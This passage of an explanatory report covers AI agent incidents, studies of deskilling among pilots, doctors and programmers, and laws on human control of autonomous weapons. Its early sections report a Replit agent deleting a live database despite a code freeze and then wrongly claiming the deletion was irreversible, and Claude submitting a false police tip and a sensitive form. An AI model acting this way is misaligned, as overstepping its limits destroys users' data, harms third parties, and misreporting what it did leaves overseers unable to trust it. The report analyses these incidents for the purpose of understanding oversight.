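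In September 2026 Anthropic also estimated that Claude had led, under human supervision, 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate depends on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so Claude was in effect helping to assess its own contribution. The rise is probably too large to be only an artefact of these ratings, but the exact percentage deserves little weight.

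METR has also examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. According to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check these estimates properly because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

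### The deleted database at Replit

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was trying out an agent from Replit, whose service builds programs from plain-language requests, and posting about it day by day on X. On about the ninth day, the agent deleted the live database of the application he was building, although Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told it to change nothing without his permission. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

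Lemkin was relying on the agent to diagnose a failure that it had caused. The agent then produced messages stating that the deletion could not be undone, but Lemkin tried Replit's restore function anyway, and it worked. If he had believed the messages, he might have given up on data that he could still recover.

Some news coverage repeated the agent's statement that it had "panicked". A model generates explanations of its actions the same way it generates other text, so the statement is poor evidence of what went wrong.

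The simpler cause, which Replit could fix, was that Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction in a conversation, and the agent was still able to delete the data. A factory would have the same weakness if it relied on a sign asking workers not to start the heater while the tank was empty. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. It would also add a mode in which the agent can discuss and plan changes without making any. Separating the databases is close to an interlock, because it works whether or not the model follows instructions.

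Models have improved a great deal since Replit's early agent, but they still make such mistakes. Anthropic keeps an internal log of them, which includes an attempt to restructure a live database and the deletion of shared copies of code after Claude misinterpreted an instruction. The company attributes these to the model taking more initiative than the user intended.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

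Lemkin discovered his loss quickly because the database was his own. When an agent's mistake affects a stranger, the user may have no reason to check for it.

In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website for information about unsolved murders, Fortune reported in October. The police system marked the tip as spam, so it apparently misled nobody. Anthropic took about two months to find the submission. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

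Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, covers several kinds of incident on real websites, including some run by federal, state and local agencies. In one kind, Claude submitted a sensitive form that it should not have sent. The company did not name the organisations, partly at their request, but said that it had notified each agency and briefed the White House. It described the impact of the cases found so far as minimal.

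That seems fair for this tip, but luck played a part. If the tip had looked more credible, detectives could have spent days on it or questioned an innocent person. There may also be more cases than those "found so far", since one can go unnoticed for two months even at a company that studies its own models closely. Most businesses that use agents have no team looking for such errors.

A permission prompt might have stopped the form from being sent, because a tip to the police stands out among routine commands. But the testers' results suggest that a person who had already approved 50 other actions could easily have approved this one. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which is a more reliable barrier.

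## Pilots, doctors and programmers: what has been measured about skill and judgement

When a company switches off a faulty agent or a hospital's software goes down, people have to do the work themselves, and delegation may have weakened the skills they need. The most informative studies measure what people can still do after the machine is taken away, because good results with the machine running can hide a loss of skill.

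### Air France 447 and a test in the simulator

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on autopilot when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. Without a reliable reading, the autopilot switched off and left two co-pilots to fly by hand while the captain was resting. The aircraft was still flyable, but one co-pilot kept pulling the nose up until the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. It fell into the Atlantic less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people aboard died.

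The BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, reported in 2012 that a stall warning had sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never recognised the stall. The warning was confusing because it stopped when the measured speed became very low and started again when a pilot correctly lowered the nose. The co-pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. The crash shows how badly a sudden handover can go, but it is weak evidence of deskilling because these pilots may never have had the skill they needed.

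Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested the manual flying skills of 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, taking away the automatic systems in stages. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours' experience, mostly in highly automated aircraft. A second pilot carried out routine tasks on request but gave no advice.

The pilots' hand-flying skills held up fairly well. During arrivals with the autopilot and the on-screen steering guidance both off, they strayed from 1 of 48 assigned courses and 5 of 48 assigned altitudes, compared with no courses and one altitude when the autopilot was on.

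The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight computer, which normally keeps track of the aircraft's position and what comes next. Seven of the 16 were off by two nautical miles or more in judging where to break off the landing, and six then failed to fly the published heading. Three descended below the minimum safe altitude for the approach. Only one pilot made no errors in this part of the test.

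The researchers then blocked the simulator's airspeed system, much as ice had done on Air France 447. Fifteen pilots worked out what was wrong, but 15 also set off the stall warning, eight of them at least four times. Fourteen of those who did lowered the nose at the first warning, unlike the Air France co-pilot, but only five added power.

Pilots whose minds wandered more often during the session made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). On autopilot, the pilots reported thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time, compared with 7% when they flew by hand without guidance. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots maintain their thinking skills by mentally following what the computer does, and lose them if they let their minds drift. That is plausible, but pilots who daydream might also navigate badly without a history of using automation.

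The study also had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group from less automated aircraft, so it shows which skills were weak more clearly than it shows that automation had weakened them. In a 1971 experiment, pilots who stopped flying for four months kept most of their manual skills but forgot much of the procedure, which supports the distinction between the two kinds of skill.

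### Endoscopists in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop cancer later.

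Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

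But other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, 74% more than in the first. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors may have hurried. Budzyń and colleagues still found a drop after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for unrecorded differences and had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

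With the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, down from 28.4% without help a few months earlier. If the doctors had become worse only when working alone, and the software helped as expected, the rate with the software should have been above 28.4%. Different patients or more hurried examinations could have lowered the rates both with and without the software. But the drop from 28.4% to 25.3% may be due to chance, so it does not rule out deskilling.

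To establish the cause, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, then compare how well the two groups perform unaided over the same months. A change in screening policy would affect both groups equally.

Even if AI did cause the drop, the doctors may have kept their skill but paid less attention when the software was off, because they had got used to waiting for it to mark something. Three months seems too short for doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience to forget what an adenoma looks like, especially as they still did almost half of their examinations without the software.

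### Attempts to repeat the result

A Norwegian trial followed doctors before, during and after their use of AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,013 examinations by 13 doctors in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They counted examinations that found at least one growth of 5 mm or more, so the figures in the table are not directly comparable between countries.

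| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more growths with the software. Their combined rate was still higher after they stopped using it than before they started, but mainly because the doctors who found the fewest growths did few of the later examinations. That difference almost disappears once the analysis accounts for which doctor did each examination. The experienced doctors' rate hardly changed. Their results make a drop as large as the Polish one unlikely but don't rule out a smaller one.

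Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors no longer had it at all. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using the software. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the AI, perhaps because some of them ignored it, and those who did were unlikely to become dependent on it.

A Japanese hospital put adenoma detection software in half of its examination rooms for three years. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) found no decline in detection rates in the rooms without it, and doctors who had started with high rates improved there too. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring but points out that the study covered a single centre and that the research team included developers of the software. Doctors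 may also improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill caused by AI.

On balance, the evidence that AI makes experienced endoscopists worse is suggestive but weak.

### When the advice is wrong

Experiments on wrong advice give clearer results, because researchers can control the machine's recommendations. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

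Language models can also write a persuasive argument for a wrong diagnosis. In a randomised trial described in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. The researchers gave one group error-free suggestions and inserted serious errors into some of the suggestions for the other group.

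The second group scored 14 percentage points lower, according to *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (Qazi, 2026), the outline of a talk by one of the researchers. Qazi describes the comparison group as unassisted, but NEJM Clinician's account shows that it had correct advice. The 14-point gap therefore combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice, and does not show how much worse the physicians did with bad advice than they would have done alone.

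Another simulated study, with 223 health professionals, did include an unaided baseline. Wrong AI advice lowered their accuracy significantly below that baseline, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. Correct advice greatly improved their accuracy, so the overall effect depends on how often the AI is wrong.

### Programmers who learn with AI

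Unlike pilots and doctors, who may lose a skill they already have, a junior programmer who delegates to AI from the start may never acquire one. In early 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published a randomised experiment on this for Anthropic. They had 52 software developers complete tasks with a programming library new to them, and gave half of them an AI assistant. All of them then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant averaged about 50%, compared with 67% for the others, and did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

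How developers used the assistant seemed to matter. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such trials, reports that developers who used it to understand the code kept most of what they would otherwise have learned. They asked about concepts, for example, or had the assistant explain the code it wrote. Those who handed over the work scored lowest, as *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) also notes. But the developers chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for explanations may have been more motivated learners anyway. Only the average effect of having the assistant was tested by random assignment.

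Anthropic sells a programming agent, so it had no commercial reason to want this result. Still, the developers took the quiz right after a short session. Nobody knows whether they would have caught up after a month on the job, or ever needed to know the library that well.

Trials outside programming have found both gains and losses in later unaided performance. In a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained after a week. The gain was concentrated among people who used the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had it generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants in total, AI improved immediate performance but lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. Most of the decline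 was among people who asked for solutions rather than hints.

People can also misjudge their own ability after using AI. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which participants who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. The gap may exist because weaker solvers asked for help more often. Either way, a manager who judged the participants who asked for help by their scores with AI would have overestimated what they could do alone.

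### Handing over personal judgement

Some people also ask chatbots to make personal and moral decisions for them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations in which users let the chatbot judge right and wrong for them or make decisions that depend on the users' own values, and for conversations that could leave someone with false beliefs.

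Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). The other two kinds were less common, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe case of any kind, compared with under 1% of those about software.

In one pattern, users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner and apparently sent the chatbot's messages word for word. Some later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs in 0.018% of conversations that people had acted against their own values. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, that would be 18,000. The true number is probably higher, because someone who regrets a message has little reason to go back and tell the chatbot.

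Users rated these conversations more positively than average, so a company that trains its models on users' approval could encourage the habit without meaning to. Among the conversations users chose to rate, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers don't know why.

These figures measure a risk within single conversations, not a decline in anyone's judgement. The classification was also fairly coarse. More than 95% of the AI's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels. Asking for advice can also be sensible. Sharma and colleagues, for example, do not count it as a loss of power over one's life when someone who has GPS can no longer navigate by the stars.

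### Better results and a weaker fallback

AI can improve results even if it weakens people's skills. The best evidence of improvement comes from a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, which Gommers and colleagues published in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. In one group, software sorted the mammograms by risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest risk. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram.

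Screening with AI caught 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and did not produce more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common, though this difference could be due to chance. Interim results had shown that radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

AI also improved results in a large study of colonoscopy at US veterans' hospitals. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) reports that adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at hospitals that received the software, and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. It says the effect on doctors' skills is still unknown. The Swedish trial likewise measured how well screening worked, not how well its radiologists would later read without AI. They might get worse because they read fewer images, or better because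 the software sends them more of the difficult ones.

Suppose that radiologists find 74% of cancers unaided and 80% with software. Ten years later they find only 65% unaided but still find 80% with the software, so the hospital's records show no change. On a day when the software fails, they miss 35 of every 100 cancers, instead of the 26 they would have missed ten years earlier.

Patients are better off on average as long as the software works more than 60% of the time. If it works 99% of the time, the radiologists find 79.85% of cancers overall, up from the original 74%. A hospital could therefore reasonably accept some deskilling. The danger is a failure that lasts for weeks, affects every hospital at once, or goes unnoticed because the people who should notice it have lost the skill to do so.

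Deskilling could also make the software look better than it is. In the Polish study, detection was 2.9 points higher with the software than without it during the same months. A trial that began in those months would have counted this difference as a benefit of AI, although the doctors had found more adenomas before the software arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some earlier trials overstated the benefit for this reason.

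### When people and AI do worse together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The second result is evidence against the assumption that two judges are better than one, which is often why employers keep a person in charge of the final decision.

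The result depended on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. One set of experiments in the analysis used the same design for several tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
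| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI. People who could hardly tell a fake review from a real one had little basis for deciding when the AI was wrong, and their interventions lowered accuracy by four points.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 physicians access to a language model. These physicians scored 76%, compared with 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians with access apparently ignored much of the model's good advice, which is the opposite mistake from automation bias.

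The pattern has continued with generative AI, which produces text or images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers on it. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. The second figure comes from the small share of experiments that also tested the AI by itself. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong.

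These results support delegating a task completely once the AI is clearly better at it, but that would also remove the practice that keeps people able to overrule it. The experiments give little guidance on this trade-off because they mostly measured immediate performance. They also measured average scores, and a person who makes the average slightly worse may still be worth keeping involved if they prevent a rare disaster.

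Dividing work better between people and AI may avoid some of the loss. In the 2026 analysis, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task than when both worked on all of it. This is only a correlation, and researchers may have divided the tasks that were easiest to divide.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

One remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and similar methods in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Participants who had to decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it followed wrong advice less often than those who saw the advice and an explanation immediately. They also liked these versions less, which gives software companies a reason not to offer them.

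In a 2022 experiment by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, veterinary radiologists who recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether or not the AI was right. Asking people to judge first therefore suits tasks where they trust the machine too much, but could do harm where they already trust it too little, as Goh's physicians seem to have done.

Warnings about doubtful advice can also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians judged six cases with advice from ChatGPT. For three of the cases, the advice contained serious errors planted for the trial. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT usually was and a red, amber or green light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage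 points higher than the other half. But the light is also a machine's judgement, and it would fail if all the models made the same mistake. Physicians could also come to trust green lights without reading the case.

An assistant can give learners hints instead of answers. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this in a trial of nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, published in 2025. Students who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot did 17% worse on a later exam, taken without it, than students who had never had one. A version designed to give hints mostly avoided this harm. This is stronger evidence than the usage patterns in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, because Bastani's team decided which students got which version.

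Researchers have tested manual practice less than one might expect, given how popular it is. In 1996 Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy had people monitor an automated system in a simple flight simulation. Those who took back manual control for ten minutes partway through were better at noticing the automation's failures afterwards. This shows that a short spell of manual work can restore attention, but it doesn't show that manual work preserves a skill for years.

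Practice also has to cover the right skills. Pilots in Casner's study who had practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better in the simulated failures than those who had not, perhaps because airlines rehearse only a few familiar faults. Eleven of the 16 pilots sometimes switched off the autopilot to maintain their hand-flying skills, but none practised navigating without the flight computer, where they made the more serious mistakes.

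## Laws and military directives that require a human decision

Few of the remedies that researchers have tested appear in law. Governments and armed forces have mostly required that a person keep some kind of control over the machine, without specifying what that person must do. The main examples are a US military directive, a text from the UN talks on autonomous weapons, and an article of the European Union's AI Act.

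### Directive 3000.09

The US defence department issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* quotes the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" with no further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. As Sari (2026) points out in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the directive defines an operator as a person, so software cannot select targets for a semi-autonomous weapon.

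The meaning of "a specific group" is less clear. The directive's example is a particular formation of enemy tanks. In a hypothetical case from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against such a formation 20 minutes after detecting it, but the tanks have scattered to hide by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for single tanks, the directive does not make clear whether they are carrying out the operator's choice or making their own.

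The directive chiefly requires that a weapon's design leave its users room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to the Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*. The phrase has no agreed definition. American diplomats explained in 2016 that it was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the situation. This is reasonable, since a Patriot crew facing a ballistic missile cannot deliberate like an officer planning to bomb a building. But the phrase sets no minimum for either, so it rules out very little. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each target could call that appropriate, and it would be hard to prove otherwise from the wording.

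The directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development starts and again before troops receive them, but it bans no weapon. The deputy defence secretary can waive these reviews if the need is urgent. Operator-supervised weapons that defend a base or ship against sudden attack are exempt. Just Security interprets the directive to mean that the United States does not currently authorise fully autonomous offensive weapons, and knows of no reports that the country has used any. But the Pentagon has not confirmed this, and it has disclosed little about which weapons it has reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*.

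The directive does not require a human operator to be in the loop, although a Pentagon official said in June 2026 that under it an operator "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. A supervised defensive weapon may fire unless its operator stops it, which puts the operator on the loop rather than in it. A fully autonomous weapon that passed its reviews would not need anyone to approve individual attacks.

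Unlike the level of judgment, other requirements are concrete enough for an inspector to check. The military must show that a weapon works reliably under realistic conditions, limit the area in which it operates and make it possible to end an attack.

### The order to rewrite it

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews from then on. One stated aim was to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

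For some weapons, whether a human makes the decision to attack depends more on policy than on hardware. The US company Anduril makes Altius drones, which can reportedly find targets and carry out a whole mission by themselves. Its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decides whether each drone attacks. A looser policy could remove that decision with little or no new engineering.

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, objected to the deadline. In a letter to Defence Secretary Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that a hasty revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also argued that an enemy would have a reason to trick an American weapon into killing civilians in an allied country, because that country's government might then close its bases or airspace to US forces. He asked six questions, including whether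 the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had any staff assigned to preventing civilian harm. He had received no reply when NOTUS spoke to him the following week.

Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons because unreliable ones are of little use to it. This gives commanders a good reason to avoid friendly fire, but it protects civilians less well, because the army that launched a drone may still consider it reliable if it hits its targets and also kills bystanders.

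The 90 days ended on 3 September. By late September the government had not published a new version, according to Tan (2026), *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua relaying a Washington Post investigation. The Pentagon has meanwhile gone ahead with reorganising its forces. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and two months later an internal memo set deadlines for establishing it, according to Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

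### The Senate's draft

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to write some of the directive into law. Its draft of the annual defence bill, described in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control. The military would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target, and collect reports of failures and near misses in one place. The draft would also forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but not for choosing nuclear targets.

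Another part of the draft would require the Pentagon to assess how AI affects soldiers' essential skills. Few other rules on autonomous systems mention this effect, but it seems worth measuring, given the airline pilots who could no longer navigate without the flight computer.

The Senate draft repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining it. It relies on an office for testing, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The committee also urged the military to "maximize uses" of the technology. The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon, and Liang was unsure whether the Senate's rules would survive.

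### What suppliers can refuse

AI companies have also tried to set limits through their contracts. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop terms that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon responded in February and March with what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions, including declaring the company a risk to the military's supply chain.

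OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time. According to the text OpenAI published, the military may not use the company's models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. The strength of this restriction depends on the policy, and Directive 3000.09 requires only appropriate human judgment.

The Pentagon reasonably objects to letting suppliers decide how the military uses their software. Voters can remove a government but not a software company, and a general cannot plan around terms that vary by supplier. However, "any lawful use" is a demanding standard only if the law is specific, and no United States statute sets out how an officer must supervise an autonomous weapon. And if one company refuses, the Pentagon can buy from another.

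### The experts' text of September 2026

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so any member can block a decision. A group of government experts spent 30 days in formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 on the possible elements of an agreement. The group finished on 5 September 2026, and 128 countries accepted the result, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

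The text describes a lethal autonomous weapon system by what it can do, whatever its makers designed it for. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, gave the details on the last day, according to a United Nations transcript. A system fits the description if people choose a category of target and the system picks which objects in it to attack. That would cover a drone that searches for propane tanks, as the Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia reportedly could. A weapon does not fit if it can attack only a group that people have identified, such as a particular formation. Anduril's Altius would probably count as autonomous, even if an operator approves every attack.

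The experts agreed that complying with the law of war requires control and human judgment. But on the last day American and Russian diplomats had several safeguards removed, according to Tan. One was a requirement that people review AI-identified targets before an attack. Others concerned ethics and whether a weapon behaves predictably and reliably. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) adds that the final text also lost its references to explainability and traceability, and to how weapons are designed and developed.

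Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, and The Washington Post relied partly on unnamed sources. But a week later Austria's delegate also complained that a few delegations had deleted important paragraphs at the last minute, according to the United Nations' transcript of the meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The loss of the target review matters most for human control, because the review required somebody to do a particular task. According to Tan, several of the deleted provisions resembled parts of Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon was then rewriting.

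The remaining text is open to interpretation. Turkey accepted it on the understanding that "control and human judgment" created no new legal standard and did not mean constant direct control of a weapon. Russia told the later meeting that each state should decide what form human control takes. Under those readings, a government could comply without changing its practices.

### The Red Cross's proposed bans

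The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) proposed more definite rules in August. It wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly and to restrict all others to targeting objects that are military by nature.

A tank or a missile launcher is military by nature. A lorry, a bridge or a petrol station can become a lawful target if an army uses it, but only someone who knows about that use can tell. The restriction would therefore leave the decisions that depend most on context to people. It would rule out targets such as the propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia and the "person" category that Russian developers gave their drone software. It would also rule out the test near Bakhmut, if the drones there really attacked whatever they saw.

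Since 2021 the Red Cross has also called for limits on how long such weapons operate and over how large an area, and for keeping them away from civilians. Under its proposals, a Ukrainian unit could no longer send drones with no link to an operator to hunt supply lorries or infantry, and attacks on these targets make up much of the fighting in that war. The unit would have to use pilots or fibre-optic drones, or give up some attacks.

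### What the review conference decided

In November the treaty's members met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate binding rules. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a protocol, a binding addition to the treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). China and Britain had welcomed the experts' text in September and asked for a next step that everyone could accept, but neither had committed to a treaty.

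The conference was due to end on Friday 20 November but ran into Saturday morning. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the draft decision changed. He supports a treaty, but he reports the same outcome as Jurist.

| Time | What the draft proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol" |
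| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Russia's delegates reportedly said they had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. The members therefore gave the experts' group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward". The Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate binding rules.

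The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. These states could write a treaty in another forum, as other groups of states did for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. The United States and Russia did not join either of those treaties. A treaty without them would not restrict their drones, though they could find it harder to buy parts or base such weapons in member countries.

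### Who answers for a strike that nobody saw

Opponents of autonomous weapons also argue that there may be nobody to hold responsible when such a weapon kills civilians. The philosopher Robert Sparrow made this case in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose an officer launches a drone without a radio link to attack military lorries, and ten minutes later it hits a school bus. The officer did not choose the bus or know it was there. The programmers did not intend the attack, and they had warned the army that their software makes mistakes. Punishing the drone would be meaningless. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons, because fighting justly requires that somebody can be held responsible for each death.

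Many military lawyers reply that commanders remain liable for how they use any weapon. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) affirms that international law applies to these systems. People who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and they may not use a weapon they cannot direct at a specific military target. An officer who sends a drone along a public road, knowing that it cannot tell a bus from a lorry, has arguably broken these rules at the moment of launch. The UN mission reasoned similarly about Minab when it found that failing to verify the target was reckless. The state is also responsible for unlawful acts by its forces, even if no court convicts an individual.

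This reply is convincing when the danger was obvious. It is less convincing when a drone has passed its tests and then fails in a way that nobody foresaw, because the officer neither intended the deaths nor recklessly risked them. Ordinary weapons cause such accidents too, for example when a jammed fin sends a bomb astray. But a software fault could send every drone that runs the software after the wrong kind of vehicle.

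Prosecutors also need evidence, and a drone operating without a communications link may leave little. The records that the Senate committee wants would help, provided the army stores them off the drone. They could include the area and target types that the officer set, the software version and its test results. Russia and the United States both maintain that existing law applies to autonomous weapons, yet they weakened a UN text that lost its references to traceability. Those references would have made existing law easier to enforce.

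Blame may also fall on the wrong person. The Pentagon official who spoke to NOTUS placed responsibility on "the human operator and the chain of command". A soldier who launches a drone on orders may have no more control over its software than Rafaela Vasquez had over Uber's braking delay. If investigators can identify only the soldier, the soldier becomes the moral crumple zone that Elish described.

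### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

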